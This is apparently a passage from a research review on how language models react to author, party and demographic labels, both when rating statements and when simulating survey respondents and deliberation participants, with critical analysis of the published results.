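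### Clear statements from unexpected authors

If a text is already clear, a party name can't be clarifying it. Germani and Spitale tested this with statements that argued openly for a position in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025).

Germani and Spitale had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from mask rules to the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a Chinese, French, American or unspecified person, or to a language model, with phrases such as "written by a person from China".

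When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a model that wrote statements and a model that rated them. Attributing the statements to a Chinese author lowered agreement in all four models. The largest average drop was 6.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On the three topics in international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. Attributing the statements to an unspecified human author made little difference, so the drop wasn't just a reaction to having an author.

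An average drop of 24 points could mean that every rating fell somewhat or that about a quarter of them fell to zero. The paper's examples are large drops. For instance, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to someone from China. It explained the 0% by saying that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common such large drops were.

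Attributing a statement to an American also lowered agreement in some cases. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was identified as American, and its explanation was that the proposal didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement rose slightly when the author was identified as Chinese and fell slightly when the author was identified as American. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.

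Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and judge the statement from that position. If so, the models weren't answering the question, which was how far they agreed with the text. An argument for Taiwan's independence is no weaker or less clear because its author is Chinese, yet the ratings seem to have partly measured how well the opinion suited its author. A similar assumption could explain why models sometimes drop a persona's opinion when it is uncommon in the persona's group.

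No people rated the statements, so the study can't show whether human readers would do the same. The statements were also unusual because models wrote them when asked for "the right position". Agreement started near its maximum, so it had little room to rise. In a University of Zurich announcement, Germani and Spitale warn about using models in content moderation, hiring and academic reviewing, though their experiment tested none of these uses.

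### Spanish posts under a rival's name

For *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the governing Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right People's Party and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. They removed the leaders' and parties' names from the posts, then had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b judge each post as 300 different personas. Each persona judged every post with no author named and with each leader named as the author, regardless of who wrote it.

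Each persona supported (+1), rejected (−1) or was neutral about (0) each post. Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered the average score by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. The flip rate, which is the share of answers that changed, differed less between Sánchez (30%) and Abascal (35%), but many of these changes were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. The share of answers that became less supportive exceeded the share that became more supportive by 7 percentage points for Sánchez and 15 for Abascal.

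Personas also reacted in opposite ways, which the average doesn't show. Their descriptions included a biography and values but no political ideology. In a separate call, Yeste and colleagues asked each persona to place itself on a left–right scale, then used the answers to sort the personas into three groups.

| Personas | Sánchez named | Feijóo named | Abascal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
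| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Left-wing personas reacted least to Sánchez's name, and right-wing personas reacted least to Feijóo's. Posts about corruption were an exception, because every name lowered support in every group. Left-wing personas became about 0.33 less supportive of these posts whether Sánchez or Feijóo was the named author.

The model had to predict how a person would receive a message, and real people judge the same proposal differently when a rival makes it, so these reactions aren't errors in the way that miscoding a manifesto is. The simulated swap effect should match the one Spanish readers would show, but no one showed these posts to Spanish readers. Yeste and colleagues could compare only how personas and poll respondents in each group ranked the leaders, using 48 monthly polls by Spain's public survey institute. Over the whole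 period, the rankings matched in all three groups.

Right-wing respondents ranked the leaders in the same order as the right-wing personas in every poll up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 polls since then, as Abascal gained on Feijóo. The model's training data ends in June 2024. One risk of using names as labels is that a model may react to a politician's earlier reputation, though these dates don't prove that old data caused the mismatch.

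The content of a post mattered much more than the name above it. When no author was named, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47 and Abascal's −0.35, a difference of 0.82. Naming Sánchez instead of Abascal changed the average score by only 0.09. However, content and authorship can't be fully separated, because a post written on behalf of the government suggests Sánchez even without his name. Yeste and colleagues flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one leader's name. The names lowered support most in implausible pairings, so some of the effect may come from the mismatch rather than dislike of the leader.

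The study tested one model, but the reaction to Abascal fits a broader pattern. Yeste and colleagues cite a large audit by Elbouanani and colleagues (2026), which changed only the name in a text and found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

### Consultation comments and summaries

No published experiment seems to have swapped group labels on comments submitted to a public consultation. None of the experiments above tested a deliberation platform either, so there is little direct evidence on whether a model that summarises residents' views would give a comment less weight if it were attributed to a different group.

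Two related studies can show whether a group label changes a model's output, but neither attributes the same text to different groups. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compares summaries of people's life stories written with and without the narrator's actual race and gender in the prompt. *Polistemics* (2026) tests how models pass on political information in Germany and the Netherlands, and includes runs with anonymous labels in place of party names.

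The existing experiments also measure the wrong outcome for a consultation. A model might code a comment correctly under either party label and still leave it out of the summary under one of them. To detect this, a researcher could have the model summarize the same set of comments many times, changing only the label on one comment, and record how often the summary includes that comment's main point under each label. Repeated runs with the label unchanged would show how much that rate varies by chance.

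### Group differences carried by wording

Even a model that ignored every label could treat groups unequally, because people in different groups tend to write about different things and in different ways. A label swap can't detect this because the wording, which causes the difference, stays the same.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 10,000 posts by 1,000 people whose demographics were known from a survey. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly chose 10 posts to recommend from sets of 100. One condition gave the models only the text of the posts. Others added information such as likes and follower counts, and the last also added each author's age, race, politics and six other attributes.

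Differences between groups appeared when the models saw only the posts' text. Compared with the posts that the models passed over, the recommended posts had a 3.5-point larger share from authors aged 65 and over and a 2.7-point smaller share from those aged 25 to 34. The shares from authors on the left and right were also larger, while the share from centrists was 4.9 points smaller. All three models under-represented Black authors in their recommendations, by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

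The models' preference for certain topics helps explain the age difference. They strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. If a model were three times as likely to choose a post on these topics as any other, and had no other preference, it would be about 50% more likely to choose a post by one of the oldest authors than a post by one of the youngest. Swapping the authors' ages in the prompt would not change its choices.

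When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical demographic association shrank by about a third, and 25 of the 78 significant associations were no longer significant. The associations that remained could reflect unmeasured features of the writing, or clues to the writer's identity that the models picked up from the text.

Adding the authors' demographics to the prompt changed the recommendations little. The models might still react to a swapped label, because these demographics were true and the models received them only after the text and the engagement figures. The comparison also averaged the three models, so opposite reactions could have cancelled out.

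A preference for news may be reasonable in a recommender, but it would be harder to justify in a consultation, where a short complaint about a late bus may matter as much as a long comment on transport policy. Testing for this preference would require comments that take the same position but come from different groups. A researcher who knows which group wrote each comment could leave the labels out of the prompt and check whether the model's summary reflects each group's comments equally often.

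## Party labels and simulated changes of mind

A simulated consultation that presents new arguments needs personas that change their minds as real people would. Wali and Tayyab tested five models for this ability using records from America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered US voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants received a balanced briefing on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after the event.

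The weekend of deliberation made Democrats and Republicans friendlier to each other. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats' ratings of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14. Ratings in a control group of 844 people hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each participant from 13 traits, including party, age, race, education, income and state. Each model answered every question twice, once with the persona alone and once with a briefing placed before the question. It had no access to its first answer when it gave the second. The difference between the two answers is the persona's simulated change of mind.

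### Hostility before and after the briefing

The main results concern five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. Four are critical (for example, that they aren't thinking clearly) and one is charitable (that they have good reasons for their views). Participants and personas rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10.

| | Average change, as published | With the charitable statement reversed |
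|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | |

The published averages count agreement with all five statements as hostility, although one statement is charitable. People's agreement with the charitable statement rose by 1.01 points, which cancelled about half of the fall in their agreement with the critical ones. Reversing that statement's score triples the human change to −0.62. Wali and Tayyab conclude that Gemini, Claude and Llama moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far as people did. On the corrected scale, Gemini moved about twice as far. Claude and Llama would also have moved about twice as far if their answers to the charitable statement, like Gemini's, hardly changed.

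The correction makes little difference to GPT-5.1's results. Its personas became more hostile on all four critical statements. The largest rise, 1.28 points, was on the statement that the other side doesn't know enough, where people's average answer stayed the same. DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. These two models most clearly failed to reproduce what happened in Dallas, though the DeepSeek, Claude and Llama runs covered only 100 personas each.

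### Swapping the party label

To test the effect of the party label, Wali and Tayyab gave each of the 194 Democratic and 132 Republican personas the opposite party and kept the other twelve traits fixed. They ran this swap only on Gemini, whose personas became less hostile under every combination of label and traits, so the swap can't explain why GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. The table gives average agreement with the five statements, scored as published.

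| Other traits taken from | Party in the prompt | Before briefing | After briefing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrat | 6.16 | 4.67 | −1.49 |
| Democrats | Republican | 6.48 | 4.61 | −1.87 |
| Republicans | Democrat | 6.26 | 4.53 | −1.72 |
| Republicans | Republican | 6.61 | 5.02 | −1.59 |

Changing the label altered the shift by 0.38 points among personas with Democrats' traits and by 0.13 among those with Republicans' traits, though the second difference was not statistically significant. With the label fixed, changing the other traits altered the shift by 0.23 points for personas labelled Democrats and 0.28 for those labelled Republicans, and both differences were significant. If Gemini had responded only to the label, these two differences would have been close to zero.

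Republicans' other traits made personas labelled Democrats soften more and personas labelled Republicans soften less. Wali and Tayyab call this effect consistent, which is true only of its size. The label's effect also changed direction, depending on the traits. Averaged over both sets of traits, the "Republican" label increased the softening by only about 0.13 points, and averaged over both labels, the traits made almost no difference.

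The clearest pattern is that personas whose party didn't match their other traits softened by an average of 1.80 points, compared with 1.54 for the rest. The gap is more than three standard errors, calculated by combining the published test statistics. Gemini may treat someone whose party is unusual for her background as a less committed partisan, which would be a reasonable guess about a real person. Researchers could check that guess against the participants' own records by testing whether people whose party was hard to predict from their other traits softened more.

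A swap effect on a change of mind also combines two separate effects, one on the answer before the briefing and one on the answer after it:

$$\text{effect on change} = (\text{after}_R - \text{after}_D) - (\text{before}_R - \text{before}_D)$$

Here *R* and *D* are the two labels. For personas with Democrats' traits, this is −0.06 − 0.32 = −0.38. Nearly all of the effect comes from the first answers, because these personas gave almost the same answers under either label once the prompt included the briefing. For personas with Republicans' traits, the label made a difference of 0.35 points before the briefing and 0.49 after it. These differences nearly cancel, so the label appears to have little effect on the change even though it affected both answers. Wali and Tayyab call the label a strong cue for personas with Democrats' traits specifically, but after the briefing it mattered only for personas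 with Republicans' traits.

The size of the correct effect is unknown. Among the participants, Republicans' average fell by 0.37 points and Democrats' by 0.07, a difference of 0.30 with a margin of error about as large. Gemini's 0.38-point effect was similar in size and in the same direction, so it isn't clearly an error. But the human figure is a raw difference between the parties, whereas the swap kept twelve traits fixed.

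Wali and Tayyab also did not repeat their temperature-0 runs, so there is no measure of how much the results vary between identical runs. Raising the temperature to 0.7 changed Gemini's average shift from −1.36 to −1.55 on the same personas and questions. That change is larger than the label's effect among personas with Republicans' traits.

### Do the models follow a stereotype?

Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. Their best evidence comes from a version of the statements that named a party instead of "those people". After the briefing, GPT-5.1's agreement rose by 0.24 points for statements about the opposing party and fell by 1.09 points for those about the persona's own party. A model would behave this way if it simulated people as becoming more partisan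 when given political information.

Gemini did the opposite, with agreement falling by 0.34 points for the opposing party and rising by 0.42 for the persona's own. Wali and Tayyab call this favouritism toward one's own party, but that description is hard to justify if they scored both parties' statements in the same way, because Gemini's personas would then have become more critical of their own side. They give no human figures for people's views of their own party, so neither model's accuracy on those views can be measured.

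Naming the party also changed Gemini's results far more than swapping the persona's label did. With the phrase "those people", agreement among Democratic and Republican personas fell by about 1.5 points, and naming the other party removed more than three quarters of that shift. Much of Gemini's apparent overreaction may come from the vagueness of "those people", whose meaning the model had to infer from the persona.

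The differences between parties don't fit a partisan stereotype very well. GPT-5.1's shift was +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans, but +0.69 for independents, who have no obvious opposing party. Wali and Tayyab also counted how often a persona moved in the opposite direction from the persona it copied, excluding cases where either didn't move. The average rate was 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most personas had at least one such reversal, but most would also have one if they moved at random on several questions.

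Another test replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as chess, gardening and the history of pasta. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75 points, even though these articles contain no argument for thinking better of one's opponents. A before-and-after difference in these models therefore partly measures the effect of adding any long text to the prompt. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the policy briefing moved GPT-5.1 up by 1.25 points and Gemini down by 0.61, so its content clearly affected both models. GPT-5.1 may have associated political material with hostility, but this test doesn't show that it did so because of the persona's party.

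Some of the excess movement may occur because models generally tend to follow whatever is in the prompt. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had rated a political statement and then seen other participants' ratings. The 12 models tended to change their answers more than people did. In 11 of them, the changes followed the other participants' ratings more closely than people's changes did, and the difference was significant in eight. This tendency would help explain why Gemini moved too far, but not why GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction.

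The main experiment also gave the models little chance to reason, since they had to reply with a single number and Wali and Tayyab switched off GPT-5.1's separate reasoning mode. When they let Gemini reason in writing first, its answers no longer shifted in the opposite direction from people's on any of the five statements, but its average shift was still 5.7 times the published human one. They did not test written reasoning on GPT-5.1, whose main problem was the direction of its shifts.

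### Reading a briefing and spending a weekend

Besides reading, the participants spent the weekend in groups of about 13 people with varied views, while the models received only text. Fishkin and colleagues write that in earlier events of this kind, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also warn that information alone can make partisans more entrenched, although Wali and Tayyab cite a large study that found almost no such effect across 52 issues. If reading alone has little effect, DeepSeek's near-zero shift could be the most realistic of the five. GPT-5.1's rise would still be too large, but the error would be smaller than the comparison with the participants suggests.

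Discussion seems to account for more of the change on some issues than on others. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned participants in a Connecticut event to discuss either airport expansion or tax-revenue sharing first, then surveyed everyone before they switched topics. The formal discussions accounted for much of the change in opinion on one issue but not on the other. America in One Room had no group that only read the briefing, so its data can't separate the effects of the briefing and the discussions.

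Simulated discussion brought GPT-5.1 closer to the participants' results. When the prompt included replies from other personas, its shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, and it moved in the wrong direction on one of the five statements instead of four. But the same change raised Gemini's shift from 6.5 to 18 times the published human figure.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the participants' policy positions had largely reverted by the following July. A persona that matched participants' views on the last day in Dallas could therefore be a poor predictor of their views months later.

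### Removing the party label

Wali and Tayyab also removed the sentence naming the persona's party, again only on Gemini. The average shift fell from 6.5 to 4.3 times the published human change, or from −1.36 to about −0.9. Gemini moved in the opposite direction from people on one statement instead of two. About two thirds of the shift remained with no party in the prompt, so conformity to a party label can't be the main reason for it.

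Even the reduction is hard to attribute to stereotyping. The statements were about "those people", and a persona with no party has no identifiable opponents, so removing the label changed the meaning of the question as well as the information the model had about the respondent. Naming the other party would not solve this, because a persona with no party has no "other" party. Policy questions would be a better test, since a persona can have a view on refugee numbers whatever her party.

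### Which traits predict a change of mind?

A July 2026 study, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, used questions less closely tied to party. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. The study analysed the answers of the 391 people who completed the survey on time. Six models simulated each person's second answer from the same comments and the person's actual first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographic traits and scores on a short personality test.

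Pohl and colleagues then used a regression to see which of these details predicted changes of mind, separately for people and for each model. In people, the first answer, the topic and familiarity with it stood out. No demographic or personality trait did, apart from a difference between part-time and full-time workers. Some traits did stand out in the models:

- ethnicity and highest qualification in GPT-5.2;
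- agreeableness, a personality trait, in Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B;
- student status in Llama 3.3 70B.

These results are weak evidence that models rely on traits that don't matter to people. Pohl and colleagues highlighted any coefficient at least two standard errors from zero, which they describe as a screening rule, not a formal test. About one coefficient in 22 would pass by chance, so with roughly 15 to 20 demographic and personality coefficients for each of six models, chance alone would produce about as many as the five listed above. People's changes of mind were also more variable than the models', so a trait could have the same effect in both and be highlighted only in a model.

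On three of the models, Pohl and colleagues left out the demographic traits, the personality scores or both, and kept the first answer and familiarity. This changed the average gap between people's second answers and the models' by less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale. However, this average can stay the same while individual predictions change in opposite directions, so the traits may still have affected many simulated people.

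The wording of the question had a much larger effect on some models. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of each topic and half saw one against it. When the statement said that everyone should receive a basic income, support among Gemini 3 Flash's personas fell by an average of 0.54 points after the comments, compared with 0.05 when the statement opposed a basic income. People's support fell by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Swapping a demographic label would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the question and not from the description of the person.

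## Whether a person's own answers displace the label

If a model used a person's answers properly, changing the label would usually matter less as the prompt included more relevant answers. Several studies vary how much information a model gets about a person, from none to more than 500 answers. Most measure how well the model then predicts the person's other answers. This doesn't show how much the model relies on the label, because better predictions don't always mean less reliance.

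### Who someone is and what else they believe

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Debate.org, a website where people debated propositions on many topics and voted for a side between 2007 and 2018. For each of 5,775 users, the models received the oldest 80% of the person's positions, 16 on average, and had to predict the rest. In one example, the user is a 23-year-old agnostic libertarian who doesn't believe in cryptids or that humans are God's main focus, and the model has to predict whether he thinks the creation of the universe requires a God.

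They tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The table gives the average macro F1 score, which weights "agree" and "disagree" equally. Guessing would score about 50%. Plain accuracy on politics and religion was up to two points higher.

| Topic | No information | Demographics | Earlier positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
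| Politics | 50.1% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 58.5% |
| Religion | 50.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| Sports | 46.4% | 48.4% | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| Technology | 47.1% | 48.4% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| All topics | 50.5% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 57.8% |

On politics, demographics alone added 7.4 points and earlier positions alone added 6.7, but the two together added only 8.4, so they mostly gave the models the same information. They overlapped partly because the demographic profiles included each user's political and religious ideology. Knowing that someone is agnostic, for example, largely tells a model whether he believes in God. On sports and technology, where such labels reveal little, earlier positions were more useful than demographics, and adding demographics to them lowered the scores slightly.

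The small gain from combining the label with a person's own answers doesn't show which source the models used when they had both. Suppose that 80 of 100 Republicans oppose a bus tax. A model that uses only the label and predicts opposition for everyone is right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 supporters. A model that uses only a related earlier answer, which correctly predicts the views of 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents, is also right 80% of the time but wrong about only four supporters. If most Democrats support the tax, swapping the party label would flip all of the first model's predictions and none of the second's.

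Scores mostly fell when the models received more than 50 of a person's positions, possibly because small models have trouble using so much text. The relevance of the content matters too. Chuang and colleagues (2024) used a belief network, a map of which opinions tend to go together in survey data, to choose what to tell a model. Giving a simulated person a single opinion brought its views much closer to those of real people on related topics, but not on unrelated ones.

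### Predicting a participant's own words

In the consensus groups that Jarrett and colleagues simulated, British participants wrote an opinion on a political question, read a draft statement for the group and then wrote a critique of it. To find out what a stand-in for an absent participant needs to know, the researchers trained versions of a model with 1 billion parameters to write the participant's critique. Every version received the question, the participant's opinion on it and the draft. Some also received one or more of the following:

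- a demographic profile, including party, religion, education and income;
- the participant's opinions or critiques on up to three other questions;
- only how strongly the participant agreed or disagreed on those other questions.

Each version's score was based on the probability it gave to the words the participant wrote. The best version used opinions and critiques from other questions, and adding the demographic profile barely changed its score. The version with only the profile did much worse.

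Writing style may explain much of this result, even though it looks as if content displaced the label. The version that received only the strength of agreement on other questions also did much worse, and that information reveals a person's views but not how she writes. Earlier critiques do show how she writes. A participant who once wrote "Totally agree one hundred per cent with this" may well write something similar again, and a model can improve its score by learning the habit. Every version also received the participant's opinion on the question itself, which left the profile little to add. And because the score covers every word of a critique, it might barely change even if the profile sometimes turned "agree" into "disagree". Jarrett and colleagues didn't swap profiles to test whether this happened.

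### Twins built from hundreds of answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University ran a much larger test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other subjects. They then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and 1,784 of the people they were modeled on, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. The main results used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

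| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500+ answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. If two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 and twins that answer 3 and 5 are all off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The hundreds of extra answers therefore helped GPT-4.1 tell people apart without bringing its answers noticeably closer to theirs. They helped far more on some outcomes than on others. For people's sense of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555.

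Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from twins given all the information differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics, 0.175 from those of a persona given no information, and 0.252 from those of the real people. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study's publication in *Science Advances*, describes the twins as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one.

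These distances don't establish stereotyping, because a perfect twin could produce the same pattern. Write a person's answer, measured from the overall average, as

$$Y = d + c + e$$

where *d* is the part that demographics predict, *c* is what her other answers add, and *e* is the part that nothing in her record predicts. A perfect twin with all the information answers *d* + *c*, a perfect demographics-only twin answers *d*, and a persona with no information answers 0. The full twin then differs from the demographics-only twin by *c*, from the persona with no information by *d* + *c*, and from the person by *e*. If the three parts are unrelated, *d* + *c* is typically larger than *c*. And *e* is larger than *c* whenever a person's other answers add less than what remains unpredictable, which must often be true when the new question is about hiring software and the old ones were about personality.

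The twins were far from perfect, and they may well have stereotyped people. Testing for stereotyping would require changing a twin's answer on gender or party while keeping the other 500 or so answers the same, and Peng and colleagues report no such swap.

The profiles of Pew's twins were more relevant because they included 71 items from a survey of political attitudes. The twins ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and still did badly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Some opinions also became almost universal among the twins. For example, 98% of them thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults (Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic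 polls capture the diversity of public opinion*, 2026).

The twins could exaggerate group differences even if their answers depended on those 71 items. Each twin gave one answer to each question, and predicting each person's most likely answer can inflate even a small difference between groups.

### Richer personas

A researcher who lacks a person's answers to relevant questions might use other details about her life. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests this with personas that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from real people's film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the answers of 30 matching personas and compared them with the group's real answers. On the General Social Survey, the average total variation distance between the two was 0.169 with film reviews and 0.163 with shopping histories. A prompt with one label,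 such as "You are male", came closer (0.151), and a prompt with no information about the person did as well as the film reviews.

Many of these personas ended up in the wrong group because the model had to guess people's demographics from their behaviour. Using people's true demographics to assign the personas generally improved the results, but using those demographics to write the personas had mixed effects and sometimes produced descriptions that focused on surface traits rather than interests and preferences.

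Personas did better when they were built from answers to the same survey, and they improved as more answers were included. Personas built from answers to 80% of the survey's questions had smaller distances than the single label on the remaining questions in all three runs (0.111 versus 0.131, 0.139 versus 0.147, and 0.153 versus 0.169). These personas also included people's true demographics, so the comparison shows that adding answers to labels helps, but not that the labels then mattered less.

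*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* restores differences between people who share a party by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its own side. In a control that replaced these political predispositions with hobbies and routines, the error in the correlations between answers was 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the full method and 1.10 between two human samples. This shows that detail alone isn't enough. But the method also adjusts the answers so that each party's totals match a real survey, so a realistic difference between the parties doesn't mean that the model relied less on the party label.

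Richer descriptions can make a simulation worse. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia, reports a "blue-shift" in which more detailed personas make simulated answers more progressive. In *Necessary for What?*, expanding a synthetic persona from four fields to nine, with details such as occupation and city, raised errors in population estimates above those of prompts with no profile.

### Changing the profile and keeping the answers

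To find out whether a person's answers displace the label, a researcher has to swap the label in prompts that contain none of the person's earlier answers, then a few, then many. At each step, she has to compare the effect of the swap with the difference between real members of the two groups who gave those same answers.

The test without earlier answers is essential because some labels have little effect even when the model has no answers to draw on. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had three models write claims that people with various demographic traits might make about 16 questions from the World Values Survey. On half of the questions, the claims took the same side whatever the trait. For example, the claims always supported government video surveillance of public places. If a researcher swapped labels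 on that question only after adding ten of the person's answers, she might conclude that the answers had displaced the label, even though the label had no effect without them.

No published study seems to have swapped a single label while varying how many of a person's own answers the prompt includes. Borah and colleagues varied the number of beliefs in the prompt, but they added labels instead of swapping them, and most of the beliefs were typical of the group rather than taken from the person.

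*Necessary for What?* comes closest to testing whether a person's own answers displace the label. In its main test, eleven open-weight models received eight of a respondent's earlier answers from a Pew survey on economic inequality or an international survey on national identity. The prompt also contained the respondent's own 15-field demographic profile, a randomly chosen respondent's profile, or no profile. When the profile was random, the researchers could sort the simulated answers by the profile in the prompt or by the respondent's actual group. If the models relied mainly on the earlier answers, group differences would appear mostly when the answers were sorted by actual group.

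The models' answers varied mostly with the income stated in the prompt rather than the respondent's actual income. In the Pew survey, real respondents with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside retirement accounts than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model's answers, the gap between these groups was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income.

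The researchers also ran the test without earlier answers. They reported how many real group differences the models reproduced with people's own profiles, and the same figures apply to random profiles. This is because, without earlier answers, a prediction depends only on the question and the profile, so giving the same profiles to different respondents and sorting the predictions by profile must give the same result. The table shows the share of real differences that the median model would have reproduced with random profiles, first in the Pew survey and then in the international one.

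| Answers sorted by | No earlier answers | Eight earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 40% / 34% | 36% / 25% |
| Respondent's actual group | 1% / 1% | 12% / 12% |

Eight answers therefore weakened the profile's influence only slightly. The decline is approximate because the figures count the differences that the models reproduced, regardless of size, and the test without answers may have covered fewer models.

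It is also hard to know how large the decline should have been. The eight answers were chosen by a fixed rule, and some may have had little to do with the question. A statistical model fitted to real respondents gives some idea of how much the answers could reveal. Its predictions also followed the random profiles, but when sorted by respondents' actual groups, they reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew survey and 15% in the international one. The language models clearly missed useful information in people's answers to the Pew survey, but the evidence that they did so in the international survey is much weaker.

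The test replaced all 15 fields at once, so it can't show which label the models followed. Newer models may also behave differently. A random profile improved the open-weight models' population estimates about as much as the correct one did, but it gave GPT-6.1 Terra only a third of the improvement.

### Leaving the label out

Deleting a label prevents a model from relying on it explicitly. When the model only has to interpret a clear comment, this costs nothing, because the label had no legitimate use. When it has to predict a new opinion, deletion discards real information about the group. Even a perfect model can then only average over the groups a person might belong to:

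$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_g P(Y \mid X, G=g)\,P(G=g \mid X)$$

In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B support the bus tax, and 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents answer "yes" to a related question. If the groups are equally large, a perfect model that isn't given the label assigns everyone who answers "yes" an 80% chance of supporting the tax. The correct figures are 90% in group A and 63% in group B. The table shows how much of the real 40-point difference in total support remains as the prompt includes more independent answers of this kind.

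| Related answers in the prompt | Simulated difference between groups without the label |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| One | 14 points |
| Three | 26 points |
| Eight | 37 points |

Deleting the profile therefore does little harm when a model has many relevant answers and uses them well. The models in *Necessary for What?* had eight answers each, and deleting the profile still reduced the share of real differences between groups that the median model reproduced from 41.8% to 22.6% in the Pew survey. Other results hardly changed. The median model's error on individual answers rose by about 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the international one, and population estimates, which were already off by 22 to 51 points, worsened by less than a point.

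A researcher can also delete only some of the labels, which mainly weakens comparisons that use the deleted fields. Dropping five fields, including religion, barely reduced the total number of differences the median model reproduced in the Pew survey, but for differences between religious groups the share fell from 23% to 13%. *Necessary for What?* recommends including only the fields that define the groups a study will compare. The researcher can still sort the answers by the other fields afterwards, since the survey has already recorded them. But when a researcher keeps a label to compare groups, many of the differences it restores come from the model's assumptions about the group rather than from anything the respondents said.

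Privacy is a stronger reason to delete the whole profile than to shorten it. In the Pew data, four demographic fields alone singled out 0.1% of respondents and the eight earlier answers alone singled out 18%, but together they singled out 90%.

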